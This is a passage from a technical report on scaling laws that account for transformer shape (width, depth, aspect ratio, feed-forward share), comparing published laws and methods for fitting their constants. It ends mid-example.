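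The two best ratios differ by about three times their combined standard error. Liu and Gore call the variation between families modest given the uncertainties. The difference could be real, or the standard errors could be too small because they are calculated by assuming that the formula is exactly right.

### Predictions for four models of equal size

The four models introduced at the start of the report show how this law differs from Chinchilla's. Each has about 6.44 billion layer weights and trains on 140 billion tokens, so with the Chinchilla coefficients, the token term is 1,084/(140 billion)^(1/3), or 0.209 nats, for all four. The other parts of the law depend on shape.

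| Layers | Width | Width part (nats) | Depth part (nats) | Predicted loss | Loss from Chinchilla's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.047 | 0.373 | 2.413 | 2.174 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 2.180 | 2.176 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 0.132 | 0.047 | 2.172 | 2.177 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.186 | 0.023 | 2.203 | 2.177 |

The two laws agree within 0.005 nats for the middle two models, whose aspect ratios of 128 and 45 lie near the range of Chinchilla's own models. They differ more at the extremes, where the separate-term law predicts a loss 0.24 nats higher for the 8-layer model.

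The new law predicts a loss 0.008 nats lower with 64 layers than with 32, whereas Fahim and Karim measured a loss 0.119 nats lower for the 32-layer model. With the Pythia coefficients, the 64-layer model's predicted advantage grows to 0.059 nats. No plausible error in these coefficients would reconcile the law with Fahim and Karim's result, but that result is doubtful because they used the same learning rate for both models.

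### The best shape at a fixed size

To find the best shape, a developer holds the parameter count fixed and looks for the width that minimises the width and depth parts together. Since N = 12m²ℓ, the depth is ℓ = N/(12m²). Substituting this into the size term leaves one variable:

c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N

A wider model lowers the first part and raises the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

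c_m/m² = 24c_ℓm/N

Putting 12m²ℓ back in place of N and multiplying both sides by m gives

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ

At the best shape, limited width therefore accounts for twice as much loss as limited depth. The factor of 2 is there because N grows with the square of width but only in proportion to depth, so a given percentage of extra width costs twice as many parameters. Rearranging gives the best aspect ratio:

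m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

For Chinchilla's models, the best ratio is 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64. Neither N nor D appears in the formula, so the best ratio is the same for every model size and amount of training.

With m and ℓ growing together, N grows as the cube of either one, and the whole size term shrinks as N^(−1/3):

c_N/N^(1/3), where c_N = 3^(4/3) × c_m^(2/3) × c_ℓ^(1/3)

The Chinchilla coefficients give a c_N of about 327. The law is now a fixed-shape law in N and D, with both exponents equal to 1/3. For a fixed compute budget, and so a fixed product ND, the loss is lowest when the size and token terms are equal. The token, width and depth terms are then in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

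For example, multiplying compute by 64 makes N and D each eight times larger, so width and depth each double. All three terms halve, and so does the reducible loss.

At the same training budget as the four models above, about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the law's predicted loss is lowest, at 2.168 nats, for a model with 47 layers and a width of about 2,980, trained on 181 billion tokens. The 32-layer model trained on 140 billion tokens is only 0.012 nats worse, even though it has twice the aspect ratio and about 30% more layer weights.

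The advice on tokens is less settled than the advice on shape. Liu and Gore also fitted the same 235 points with a single term in N, which gave a c_N of 374 instead of 327. With that value, the best split is about 24 tokens per parameter instead of 36. Part of the gap arises because the two fits count parameters differently. The sizes listed for Chinchilla's models include embeddings and exceed 12m²ℓ. Some of those models also do not have the best shape, and the single term in N has to account for the extra loss.

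### When the exponents differ

The constant ratio depends on α and β being equal. In the general case, the gain from extra width at fixed N cancels the cost of reduced depth where

α × c_m/m^α = 2β × c_ℓ/ℓ^β

As models grow, m must therefore stay proportional to ℓ^(β/α). Combining this with N = 12m²ℓ shows how the best ratio changes with size:

m/ℓ grows as N^((β − α)/(α + 2β))

The best ratio rises with model size if β is larger than α and falls if β is smaller. In the free fit by Liu and colleagues, α = 0.98 and β = 1.2, so the ratio grows as N^0.065 and should be about 35% higher for a model with a hundred times as many parameters. But the standard error of β is 0.3. If α stays at 0.98 and β changes by one standard error, the best ratio falls by 12% over the same range (β = 0.9) or rises by 83% (β = 1.5). The fit therefore doesn't establish whether the best ratio rises or falls with size,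 or how fast.

The same result explains what happened to the Gemstones law. The ratio falls towards zero only if the fitted β is smaller than α. The fit that kept the N term must have put the two exponents close together or in the opposite order.

Several studies have measured how the best shape changes with size. If the three-part law is right, each trend implies a value of β/α.

| Source of the trend | Size range | Best ratio grows as | Implied β/α |
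|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, byte-level text models | 0.3 to 50 million | N^(−0.19) | 0.6 |
| Exponents fixed at 1 | Any | Constant | 1 |
| Free fit to Chinchilla's models | Chinchilla's range | N^0.07 | 1.2 |
| Dey and colleagues, text models | 50 million to 1.5 billion | N^0.20 | 2 |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models*, particle physics | 10 to 100 million | N^0.5 | No finite value |

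The last row is a limit of the formula. As β grows, the exponent on N approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. If the best width grew exactly as the square root of N, the best depth would stay constant. The trend in *How to scale your HEP ML models* is only approximate, so it does not prove that the best depth was constant, but it suggests that depth stopped helping much sooner in those models than a 1/ℓ term allows.

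The measured trends range from a falling ratio to the steepest possible rise. Differences in training recipe and data could explain some of this variation, since the physics models do not process text. The table does not support using one value of β/α across settings.

Actual model families do not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues found that depth in Chinchilla's models grows as about m^0.67, so larger models are wider relative to their depth. Equal exponents would make depth proportional to the width m. They suggest that small models may depart from this proportionality because the output matrix holds a large share of their parameters, or because the law leaves out terms that combine width and depth. In the three largest GPT-3 models, depth is proportional to width. But developers also choose shapes for other reasons, including speed on their hardware, so these proportions are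 not evidence of what minimises loss.

A law that accounts for shape can be useful even when its trend with size is uncertain. Sun and colleagues fitted two formulas to their 152 shapes, then tested each on model sizes they had left out of the fit. One formula added a penalty for departing from a best depth that changes with N. The other was separable, with separate terms for width and depth. A law in size alone had an error of 0.0844 nats, the separable law 0.0720 and the depth-penalty law 0.0701. The separable law was slightly worse at predicting loss but better for choosing a shape. The shapes chosen with it had losses on average 0.0016 nats higher than the best available shape, compared with 0.0060 for the depth-penalty law.

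### What a wrong ratio costs

Suppose both exponents are 1 and a model has the wrong aspect ratio. Let r be the model's ratio divided by the best one, so a model with r = 2 is twice as wide for its depth as it should be. At fixed N, width scales as r^(1/3) and depth as r^(−2/3), so the width term of the loss changes by a factor of r^(−1/3) and the depth term by r^(2/3).

At the best shape, width accounts for two thirds of the size term and depth for one third. The size term at ratio r, relative to its lowest value, is

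(2r^(−1/3) + r^(2/3))/3

If a developer uses the wrong ratio at every size but still splits compute optimally between N and D, the reducible loss is multiplied by the square root of this factor. Since that loss falls as C^(−1/6), matching the loss at the right ratio takes more compute, by the cube of the factor.

| r | Aspect ratio if the best is 64 | Increase in the size term | Compute needed to match the best shape |
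|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8 | 42% | 2.84 times |
| 1/4 | 16 | 19% | 1.69 times |
| 1/2 | 32 | 5.0% | 1.16 times |
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 5.8% | 1.19 times |
| 4 | 256 | 26% | 2 times |
| 8 | 512 | 67% | 4.63 times |

Near the optimum, the increase is roughly (ln r)²/9, so the disagreement between the Chinchilla and Pythia fits matters little. A developer who chose a ratio of 37 when the best was 64 would raise the size term by about 3% and need about 10% more compute.

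Liu and Gore state that aspect ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss by less than 5% over its value at the compute-optimal point, but the formula gives an increase of about 6.8% at both ends of that range. The size term there is 13.6% above its minimum, and it accounts for half of the reducible loss at the compute-optimal point. To keep the increase under 5%, the ratio has to lie between about 24 and 157. Shape still matters within this narrower range, because recovering from a 5% increase in reducible loss takes about a third more compute.

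The formula also predicts the loss gaps that other studies measured between models of similar size. The table uses the Chinchilla coefficients, and a positive number means the second shape has a higher loss.

| Study | Shapes compared (width × layers) | Predicted gap (nats) | Measured gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthBench, standard design | 1,216 × 16 and 896 × 32 | +0.019 | +0.023 |
| Fahim and Karim, 3 billion parameters | 3,072 × 24 and 2,432 × 40 | −0.017 | −0.015 |
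| Dey and colleagues, CompleteP | 1,984 × 32 and 832 × 179 | +0.189 | +0.044 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1,600 × 48 and 4,288 × 6 | +0.285 | At most about 0.07 |

The predictions are within 0.004 nats of the measurements for the first two pairs, whose aspect ratios lie between 28 and 128. Different training text would change the coefficients, so some of this agreement may be luck. For the other two pairs, which each include an extreme shape, the predicted penalty is at least four times the measured one.

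The fit to Chinchilla's models contains no information about shapes this extreme. Liu and colleagues also expect the separate terms to be accurate only when both width and depth are large, which is clearly not true of a 6-layer model. The N term in the Gemstones law could also explain the gap. If a term in N accounted for most of the loss's dependence on size, the width and depth coefficients could be several times smaller, and the law would have a similar best ratio but a much flatter minimum. Dey's results fit this pattern. Their best ratio at 1.5 billion layer weights was 62, close to the 64 from Chinchilla's models, but moving away from it raised the loss far less than the three-part law predicts. The penalties in the previous table are therefore best treated as upper estimates for well-tuned models that are more than about four times too wide or too narrow.

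## Laws that adjust a parameter-count law for shape

The separate-term laws break up Chinchilla's size term. A second family keeps the law in N and D whole and corrects its prediction for shape. If P(N, D) is the fixed-shape prediction, the corrected loss is either

L = P(N, D) × g(shape)  or  L = P(N, D) + h(shape)

This form suits a developer who already trusts a law in N and D, because the correction may need only one extra constant. But if g and h contain neither N nor D, the form assumes that the best shape is the same at every model size and for every amount of training. The correction also cannot change the best number of tokens per parameter, because it stays constant as the developer trades N against D at a given shape.

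Fahim and Karim proposed an additive depth penalty, in a law with seven constants and no irreducible loss. The penalty is zero up to the critical depth, so the law cannot rank shallow models of equal size by shape. For example, a model with 8 layers of width 8,192 and one with 20 layers of width 5,181 have the same 12m²ℓ, and both are shallower than the critical depth that the logarithmic rule gives for their width. The law therefore predicts the same loss for both, apart from the effect of embeddings.

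### One curve for each dimension of a vision transformer

An early method for extrapolating shape as well as size came from image models. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch much as a language model processes a token. They wanted the best width, depth and feed-forward size (the inner dimension of the feed-forward block) for a given amount of training compute. For each of these dimensions they fitted a separate curve:

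error = p/x^a + (q·x^b + u)/C^c + e₀

Here x is the dimension in question and C is the training compute. The error is the share of images that a simple classifier gets wrong when trained on the model's outputs for ten labelled examples per category. The first term is the error from x being too small. The second is the error from too little training, and it grows with x because a larger model processes fewer images for the same compute. The constant e₀ is a lower bound on the error.

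Chinchilla's law has the same structure. Substituting D = C/(6N) turns it into

L₀ + A/N^α + 6^β·B·N^β/C^β

The vision law puts one dimension in place of N, lets b differ from c and adds u. That makes seven constants for each dimension. For a given compute, the error is lowest at

x* = (p·a·C^c/(q·b))^(1/(a+b))

so the best value of x grows as C^s, with s = c/(a + b). When Alabdulmohsin's group changed the number of labelled examples from 10 to 5 or 25, the separate exponents moved but s hardly did.

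The curve for one dimension is valid only if the other two are large enough not to limit the model. The group therefore started from a large shape, with width 1,968, 40 layers and feed-forward size 6,144, and shrank one dimension at a time through six values. They trained each of the 18 shapes for three lengths of time. This takes far less compute than training every combination, but it gives only the rate at which each dimension should grow. To find a starting point, they trained small models in 64 combinations of width, depth and feed-forward size on 600 million images each, and chose a shape that was best for a small compute budget. They checked that this shape was not on the edge of the grid, where a shape just outside might have been better. The two sweeps took about 115 runs, compared with more than 400 for Chinchilla.

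| Dimension | Exponent s | Growth when compute rises tenfold | Small starting model | SoViT-400m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.22 | 18% | 608 | 1,152 |
| Depth | 0.45 | 41% | 10 | 27 |
| Feed-forward size | 0.60 | 58% | 928 | 4,304 |

The growth figures are smaller than 10^s because the group divided any increase in compute equally among the three dimensions. A tenfold increase counts as a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, for each dimension. The parameter count then grows by a factor of about 2.5, and the rest of the extra compute goes into training on more images.

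Under this recipe the aspect ratio falls as models grow, from 61 in the starting model to 43 in SoViT-400m. The exponents imply that the ratio scales as about N^(−0.19), which matches the trend Sun's group measured in small text models. Dey's group found the opposite trend in larger text models, so the vision exponents can't be relied on for language models.

SoViT-400m has the shape that the recipe gives for the compute used to train ViT-g, an earlier and larger vision transformer. It has 2.5 times fewer parameters than ViT-g and was trained on 40 billion images instead of 16 billion. The table compares the models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, at the same image resolution.

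| Model | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs per image (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoViT-400m | 428 | 1,374 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g | 1,011 | 3,208 | 90.2% |
| ViT-G | 1,882 | 5,668 | 90.4% |

This comparison changes size and shape together, but a smaller experiment separates them. At the compute used for the older ViT-B, the recipe gave a 150-million-parameter model that scored 78.5% on the ten-example test, against 76.6% for ViT-B. A version of ViT-B enlarged to 150 million parameters with the same proportions beat the original but not the reshaped model, so both size and shape contributed.

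The recipe carried over less well to labelling every region of an image, where SoViT-400m scored 43.7 and ViT-g 44.8. It is also an approximation, because it combines the three curves by adding separate terms for each dimension. This treats extra width as adding the same compute whether the model has 10 layers or 40. In reality, the compute per image depends on the product of depth and layer size, so extra width adds more compute in a deep model.

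### An aspect-ratio factor for language models

The first of the two language-model laws in this family is also the simplest. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, multiplied Chinchilla's law by a factor that depends on the aspect ratio R = m/ℓ:

L = (L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β) × (1 + εR^γ)

The constants ε and γ set how much a high ratio raises the loss. The formula has seven constants, but the researchers gave α, β and γ a single shared value to make fitting easier, which leaves five. Chinchilla's law, fitted to the same runs in the same way, has four.

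| Constant | Chinchilla's law | With the aspect-ratio factor |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| A | 7,721 | 54,754 |
| B | 68,573 | 778,340 |
| Shared exponent | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| ε | – | 0.0011 |

The factor adds 1.4% to the loss at a ratio of 64 and 3.2% at 256. Because ε is positive, predicted loss always rises with R. The law therefore has no best aspect ratio, and at fixed N and D the deepest, narrowest model always has the lowest predicted loss. Bian et al. did not need one, because they wanted the lowest loss within a limit on response time, and that limit rules out very deep models.

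The factor also multiplies L₀, so even for unlimited N and D, a model with a ratio of 256 has a loss 0.045 nats higher than one with a ratio of 64. In a separate-term law, that difference shrinks towards zero as both models grow.

Bian and colleagues trained 63 models of 80 million to about 1 billion parameters on 1.6 to 30 billion tokens. They fitted Chinchilla's law, with and without the shape factor, to the models of 80 to 313 million parameters and tested both versions on the larger ones. The factor cut the mean squared error from 0.0033 to 0.0006, so the typical error fell from about 0.057 to 0.024 nats. Relative errors were below 1.2% with the factor and 2.7% to 4.1% without it.

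The fit depended heavily on a few small models trained for much longer than the rest. Most runs used about 20 tokens per parameter. If D = 20N and the exponents are equal, the size and data terms merge:

A/N^α + B/D^α = (A + B/20^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets. When the researchers left out the 80-million-parameter models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, the fitted A was negative in both laws, which would mean that larger models do worse on the same data. The mean squared error rose to 0.12 with the factor and 0.98 without it.

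They also fitted the law to only six runs, with one randomly chosen shape for each combination of size and token ratio. This fit used 85 GPU-hours instead of 450 and still predicted the loss of the 1-billion-parameter models to within 0.72%. But six runs barely determine five constants, and the fitted value of ε rose from 0.0011 to 0.0016.

ε is hard to interpret because of how the small models' parameters were counted and how the models were trained. N includes the embeddings, which again makes shallow models look worse. In the "80M" group, the listed sizes imply that the model with 3 layers of width 640 has roughly 15 million weights in its layers, while the one with 22 layers of width 384 has 39 million. The shortest runs also lasted only about 1,500 steps, so they ended before the 2,000-step learning-rate warm-up was complete.

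### Morph-1B and a worked prediction

The main argument for wide, shallow models is speed. Layers run one after another in both training and generation, so latency (the time to produce a response) rises linearly with depth, while extra width adds little latency until the matrices become large. Bian's group found that latency differed by up to 3.5-fold between models of the same size. MiniCPM-1B took longer to respond than the much larger Qwen2.5-14B.

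Timing a shape takes little compute, so their selection method starts by timing many candidates. They then predict each one's loss, train the few that look best and compare those on downstream tasks. The three models below trained on the same 30 billion tokens. The latency is for a 256-token response to a 128-token prompt on one A100 GPU, and the accuracy is an average over downstream tasks.

| Model | Width × layers | Aspect ratio | Latency (seconds) | Accuracy |
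|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph-1B-v1 | 2,048 × 24 | 85 | 3.61 | 0.52 |
| Morph-1B-v2 | 2,560 × 16 | 160 | 2.57 | 0.52 |
| Morph-1B | 3,072 × 12 | 256 | 1.96 | 0.52 |

Morph-1B responds 1.8 times as fast as the 24-layer model. Its speed advantage over other models depends on their software as well as their shape. OPT-1.3B also has 24 layers of width 2,048 but responds in 2.55 seconds, so Morph-1B is only 1.3 times as fast as OPT-1.3B.

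The first and last of these models are a useful test pair because their ratios differ threefold. They have about 1.44 and 1.67 billion parameters, counting gated feed-forward layers and both embedding tables. The table applies both laws to them for 30 billion tokens, using the constants fitted above.

| Step | 2,048 × 24 | 3,072 × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's law: L₀ + size term + data term | 2.13 + 0.251 + 0.504 | 2.13 + 0.234 + 0.504 |
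| **Chinchilla's prediction** | **2.885** | **2.868** |
| Aspect-ratio law: L₀ + size term + data term | 2.45 + 0.142 + 0.316 | 2.45 + 0.130 + 0.316 |
| Factor 1 + 0.0011 × R^0.61 | 1.0166 | 1.0324 |
| **Aspect-ratio law's prediction** | **2.956** | **2.990** |

Chinchilla's law predicts that the 12-layer model's loss will be 0.018 nats lower, only because that model has more parameters, but the aspect-ratio law predicts that the 24-layer model's loss will be 0.033 nats lower. The published exponents are rounded to two decimals, which makes each predicted loss uncertain by several hundredths of a nat but changes the gaps between the models by only about 0.005.

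The same reversal probably explains the ranking test on the 1-billion-parameter models. The aspect-ratio law ranked them correctly, while the order from Chinchilla's law had a rank correlation of −0.40 with the actual order. The test involves only a few models, and the predicted gap of 0.033 nats is no bigger than the law's 1.2% error. The equal accuracies are consistent with a small gap, but they can't be used to determine its size.

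### Width and the feed-forward share at fixed depth

The aspect ratio does not describe how a layer's weights are split between attention and the feed-forward block. Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, proposed a law that includes this split but holds depth fixed at each model size. They fixed depth because changing it strongly affects both cost and accuracy, and because earlier work suggested that removing layers harms generalisation after fine-tuning.

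Their law is conditional, meaning that it starts from the best loss for a given N and D and adjusts it for the shape:

L = (a₀ + a₁ ln x + a₂/x) × (b₀ + b₁ ln r + b₂/r) × L_opt(N, D)

Here x = m/√N, where N excludes embeddings, and r is the number of feed-forward weights divided by the number of attention weights. L_opt is the lowest loss at that N and D, taken either from a Chinchilla fit or, for the smaller sizes, from a search over trained models. The shape part has six constants, but only five are independent, because multiplying every a by some number and dividing every b by the same number leaves the prediction unchanged.

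Unlike the aspect-ratio factor, each bracket has a minimum. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

x = a₂/a₁  and  r = b₂/b₁

Neither optimum depends on N, D or the other optimum. An additive version of the law did about as well. A version with a single bracketed term in the product x·r did much worse, which supports treating the two effects as separate.

Bian and Yu's group trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion layer weights, most of them on 100 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to the smaller sizes and tested it on the next size up. The fit to models of 80, 145 and 297 million weights gave a₁ = 0.0974, a₂ = 0.0078, b₁ = 0.0063 and b₂ = 0.0065. The best x is therefore 0.080 and the best r is 1.03, so feed-forward and attention weights should be about equal in number. Meta's LLaMA-3.2 models have 4.8 times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights.

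The group trained the recommended shapes, named Panda, and LLaMA-3.2 shapes with the same data and budget. They also trained Surefire models, whose shapes they chose for speed from those expected to match LLaMA's loss.

| Model | Width | Feed-forward size | r | Loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B shape | 2,048 | 8,192 | 4.80 | 2.803 | 54.9 |
| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 4,096 | 1.07 | 2.782 | 57.0 |
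| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 6,144 | 3.60 | 2.804 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B shape | 3,072 | 8,192 | 4.80 | 2.625 | 61.9 |
| Panda-3B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 2.619 | 62.5 |
| Surefire-3B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 2.620 | 62.6 |

With Panda-1B's loss as the reference, the fitted constants predict a loss of 2.818 for the LLaMA-3.2-1B shape and 2.806 for Surefire-1B. The measured losses are 2.803 and 2.804, so the predictions are too high by 0.015 and 0.002 nats. Nearly all of LLaMA's predicted penalty comes from its feed-forward share and almost none from its width.

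The speed gain comes partly from a feature outside the law. During generation, a model stores a key and a value for every earlier token in each attention head, and reading this store takes time. Grouped-query attention shrinks the store by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. The group found no smooth relation between the number of heads sharing a set and the loss, so they searched over that number separately and stopped when performance fell below that of a baseline with four heads per set. In Surefire-3B, seven query heads share each set, compared with three in the LLaMA shape.

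In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Surefire-3B produced up to 42% more tokens per second than the LLaMA shape, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token outputs. The paper's other headline result, a 2.1-point gain in accuracy, came from a different model, Panda-1B.

The evidence for the recommended shape is stronger at 1 billion weights than at 3 billion. Panda-1B had the lowest loss of all the 1-billion-weight variants that the group trained. At 3 billion, Panda's loss was only 0.006 nats lower than the LLaMA shape's. The group then refitted the law to the 1-billion-weight models alone and trained a second 3-billion-weight Panda, with r = 1.23 and nearly the same x. Its loss was 2.606, which is 0.013 lower than the first Panda's, although the refitted law predicts a difference of less than 0.001. Either the law omits something that affects loss, or loss varies between runs by more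 than Panda's advantage over the LLaMA shape.

The refit moved the best x only from 0.080 to 0.074, but it made the predicted loss more sensitive to x. Doubling x from its best value raises the loss by 2.4% under the refitted constants, compared with 0.7% under the first set. The group concluded that fitting to models about a third of the target's size can work better than fitting to a range of much smaller ones.

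The constant best x also hides an assumption about depth. In a standard transformer with N = 12m²ℓ,

x = m/√N = 1/√(12ℓ)

so x depends only on the number of layers, and x = 0.08 corresponds to 13 layers. All the models of 80 to 297 million weights had 12 layers. A deeper model can keep x at 0.08 only by using thinner layers, with about 6m² weights each in the 28-layer Panda-3B. At 80 layers, the same rule would leave only about 2m² weights for attention and the feed-forward block together. No run in the study comes close to that design.

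### Choosing between the two families

The four pairs of models used earlier to test the three-part law also test the aspect-ratio factor. The table gives the change in loss from the first shape to the second in each pair, using the factor's constants from above and, for the separate terms, the Chinchilla coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted.

| Study | Shapes compared (width × layers) | Separate terms | Aspect-ratio factor | Measured |
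|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthBench, standard design | 1,216 × 16 and 896 × 32 | +0.019 | −0.019 | +0.023 |
| Fahim and Karim, 3 billion parameters | 3,072 × 24 and 2,432 × 40 | −0.017 | −0.019 | −0.015 |
| Dey and colleagues, CompleteP | 1,984 × 32 and 832 × 179 | +0.189 | −0.024 | +0.044 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1,600 × 48 and 4,288 × 6 | +0.285 | +0.117 | At most about +0.07 |

The factor predicts the very wide model's loss more accurately than the separate terms do. It fails when the second shape is too deep, because it can only predict that more depth helps. The separate terms predict correctly every time whether loss rises or falls.

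The families also make different predictions about how the extra loss from a poor shape changes with model size. Laws with separate terms predict that it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/3), while laws with a constant factor predict that it stays the same percentage of the loss. In Dey's CompleteP runs, the gap between a moderate shape and a very deep one fell from 0.091 nats at 50 million layer weights to 0.044 at 1.5 billion. The N^(−1/3) rule would have reduced it to about 0.029. The larger models also trained on fewer tokens per parameter, so this comparison supports the prediction that the extra loss shrinks but does not confirm the rate.

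An adjusted law is better for estimating how much a faster shape would raise the loss, provided the developer has a reliable law in N and D and the model is within a few times the size of the fitted ones. Only the adjusted law can be used to choose the feed-forward share, since the three-part law has no term for it. The three-part law is better for choosing width and depth together or extrapolating to a much larger model, because its separate terms allow an optimal shape and let the effect of shape shrink as the model grows.

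Each of these laws needs a different precaution outside the fitted range. The penalties that separate terms predict for extreme shapes should be read as upper estimates. The conditional law should be used only at depths close to those of the models in the fit. The aspect-ratio factor needs a minimum ratio, which the developer has to set by hand. About 60 is a reasonable minimum for a standard transformer of 1 to 3 billion parameters, because Dey's group and Fahim and Karim found the lowest loss near that ratio.

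## Fitting the law and testing its predictions

Small decisions in how researchers fit the constants of a shape-aware law can change which model the law predicts is best. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 provide analysis code, and most do not meaningfully validate the law. The researchers then refitted laws in N and D to the recovered Chinchilla data and two other sets of models, changing one decision at a time. Every decision they tried affected the result.

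### Choosing the data points

A fit starts from a table of losses with one row per checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). The power law in training tokens describes well-trained models, so most groups drop the earliest checkpoints, which would otherwise skew the fitted constants.

Choosing a loss cutoff is harder. Liu and Gore dropped the 80 highest-loss points of Farseer's 404 because that cutoff gave the smallest average standard error. Standard errors are calculated on the assumption that the formula is right, so this rule favours whichever subset the formula describes best. It is safer to refit with several cutoffs and report how much the constants change.

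The fit also depends on the range of the remaining points. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted law put the optimum below 18 for budgets above 10²² FLOPs. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it put the optimum above 22. A shape study has the same problem if all its models lie on one side of the best aspect ratio.

Mid-run checkpoints add many points without extra training. Li's group found that they sometimes made fits steadier, but not reliably. McLeish and colleagues could use theirs because they trained the Gemstones at a constant learning rate. They measured loss on a fixed sample of 100 million held-out tokens because the training loss jumped slightly whenever training moved to a new chunk of data.

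A close fit is not evidence that the models trained well. In one experiment, Li's group trained every model with the learning rate that suited their largest one, which had a billion parameters. The fitting error was lower than when they tuned the rate for each model.

### Measuring the error

The error for each point is usually the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, which is close to the relative error. At a loss of 2.5 nats, a log error of 0.004 is about 0.01 nats. If the fit used raw losses instead, the same relative error would count for more in a model with a high loss, so the fit would give more weight to small, poorly trained models than to the large ones that matter most for extrapolation.

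Some researchers instead take logarithms of the whole formula, so that the exponent becomes the slope of a straight line. Li's group found this shortcut very common and advises against it because it exaggerates errors at small values. If the law includes an irreducible loss L₀, researchers also need a value for it before fitting the line, since only the reducible loss follows a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that an error in L₀ can distort the exponents.

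The distortion can be large. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.2 nats and another with eight times the parameters has a loss of 2.0. Suppose also that both have trained long enough for the data term to vanish. The table shows the power law that passes through both points for three values of L₀.

| Assumed L₀ | Exponent on N | Loss halfway between the models (on a log scale) | Loss at 64 times the larger model |
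|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 2.087 | 1.81 |
| 1.8 | 0.33 | 2.083 | 1.85 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 2.073 | 1.91 |

Halfway between the two models, the three curves differ by 0.014 nats, less than the variation between random seeds that Kaplan's group estimated. At 64 times the size, they differ by 0.10 nats.

The fit also needs a rule for combining the errors. With squared error, a point that is 2% off counts 25 times as much as one that is 0.4% off, so a single run with a loss spike can pull the whole curve towards it. The Huber loss squares errors below a threshold δ but grows only linearly above it. At DeepMind's threshold of 0.001, the 2% error counts about 5.6 times as much as the 0.4% error. Typical errors are larger than 0.001, so using this loss is close to minimising the average absolute error.

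A very small threshold makes the best constants harder to find. For the Gemstones, thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0001 gave nearly the same laws, but 0.00001 gave unstable exponents unless the search used many starting points. Li's group found that the choice of error function changed the fitted law less than most other decisions did, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

### Searching for the best constants

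The standard search algorithm, L-BFGS, starts from a guess and adjusts it until it can no longer reduce the error. The error has many local minima, so the result depends on the guess. DeepMind's procedure therefore runs the search from each of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result.

Starting the fit from a single plausible guess can be misleading. When Li's group started from DeepMind's published constants, the search returned nearly the same law, although searching from the full grid of starting points produced a fit with lower error.

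Even the full grid is not guaranteed to find the best fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested a similar grid of 3,125 starting points on four published datasets and found that its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. More starting points usually helped, but on data from Meta's Llama 3 models, 32 starting points found a better fit than 3,125.

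Mlodozeniec and Frei could measure this shortfall because they developed a search that is guaranteed to find a fit close to the best possible one. They rewrite the law so that increasing any constant increases every prediction. For any box of possible constants, two opposite corners then give the lowest and highest predictions. These bound how well any fit inside the box could match the data. The algorithm discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit found so far and splits the others until any possible improvement is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

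The method works for any sum of power laws, so it could fit the three-part law in width, depth and tokens. The tests on published data used laws with five constants, but the three-part law has seven when its exponents are free, and the worst-case running time rises steeply with each added constant.

Grids of starting points also need much more compute as constants are added. The Gemstones law with a width term, a depth term and a term in N has nine constants. Trying five values for each would take almost 2 million starting points, and McLeish and colleagues used more than 4 million.

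### Estimating uncertainty

A bootstrap refits the law to many random resamples of the points, and the spread of the fitted constants gives their standard errors.

Resampling individual checkpoints assumes that they are independent, but checkpoints from one run share an architecture, a random seed and any flaw in the training settings. With only 22 shapes among the Gemstones, this would make the width and depth constants look much more certain than they are. Resampling whole shapes avoids the problem.

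When Liu and Gore bootstrapped the Farseer data, they excluded 74 of the 1,000 refits because they failed to converge or gave nonsensical constants. Such failures suggest that the data barely determine some constants, so excluding those refits can make the uncertainty look too small. Bootstrapping also can't show that the formula is wrong, because every refit uses the same formula.

### Fixing the exponents or fitting them

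Fixing exponents makes a fit more stable but adds an assumption. When Li's group forced the size and data exponents to be equal and used only final checkpoints, the laws fitted to two of their three datasets came much closer to DeepMind's published law.

A shape-aware law with equal exponents for width and depth forces the best aspect ratio to be the same at every model size, so it makes sense to fit the law both with equal exponents and with free ones. If free exponents barely reduce the error on models left out of the fit, the data can't show whether the best ratio rises or falls with size.

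### Compute bins and the convex hull

Some methods estimate only how the best model size grows with compute, without fitting the full formula. DeepMind's simplest method sorts checkpoints by FLOPs, with 250 bins for every tenfold increase in compute. It keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss in each bin and fits a line through those models' sizes.

This method works when the models differ only in size, because each one is the best choice at some compute budget. When width and depth vary separately, some shapes are not the best at any budget. If a bin contains only models with such shapes, the method still treats the best of them as optimal.

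For example, take three checkpoints with made-up losses:

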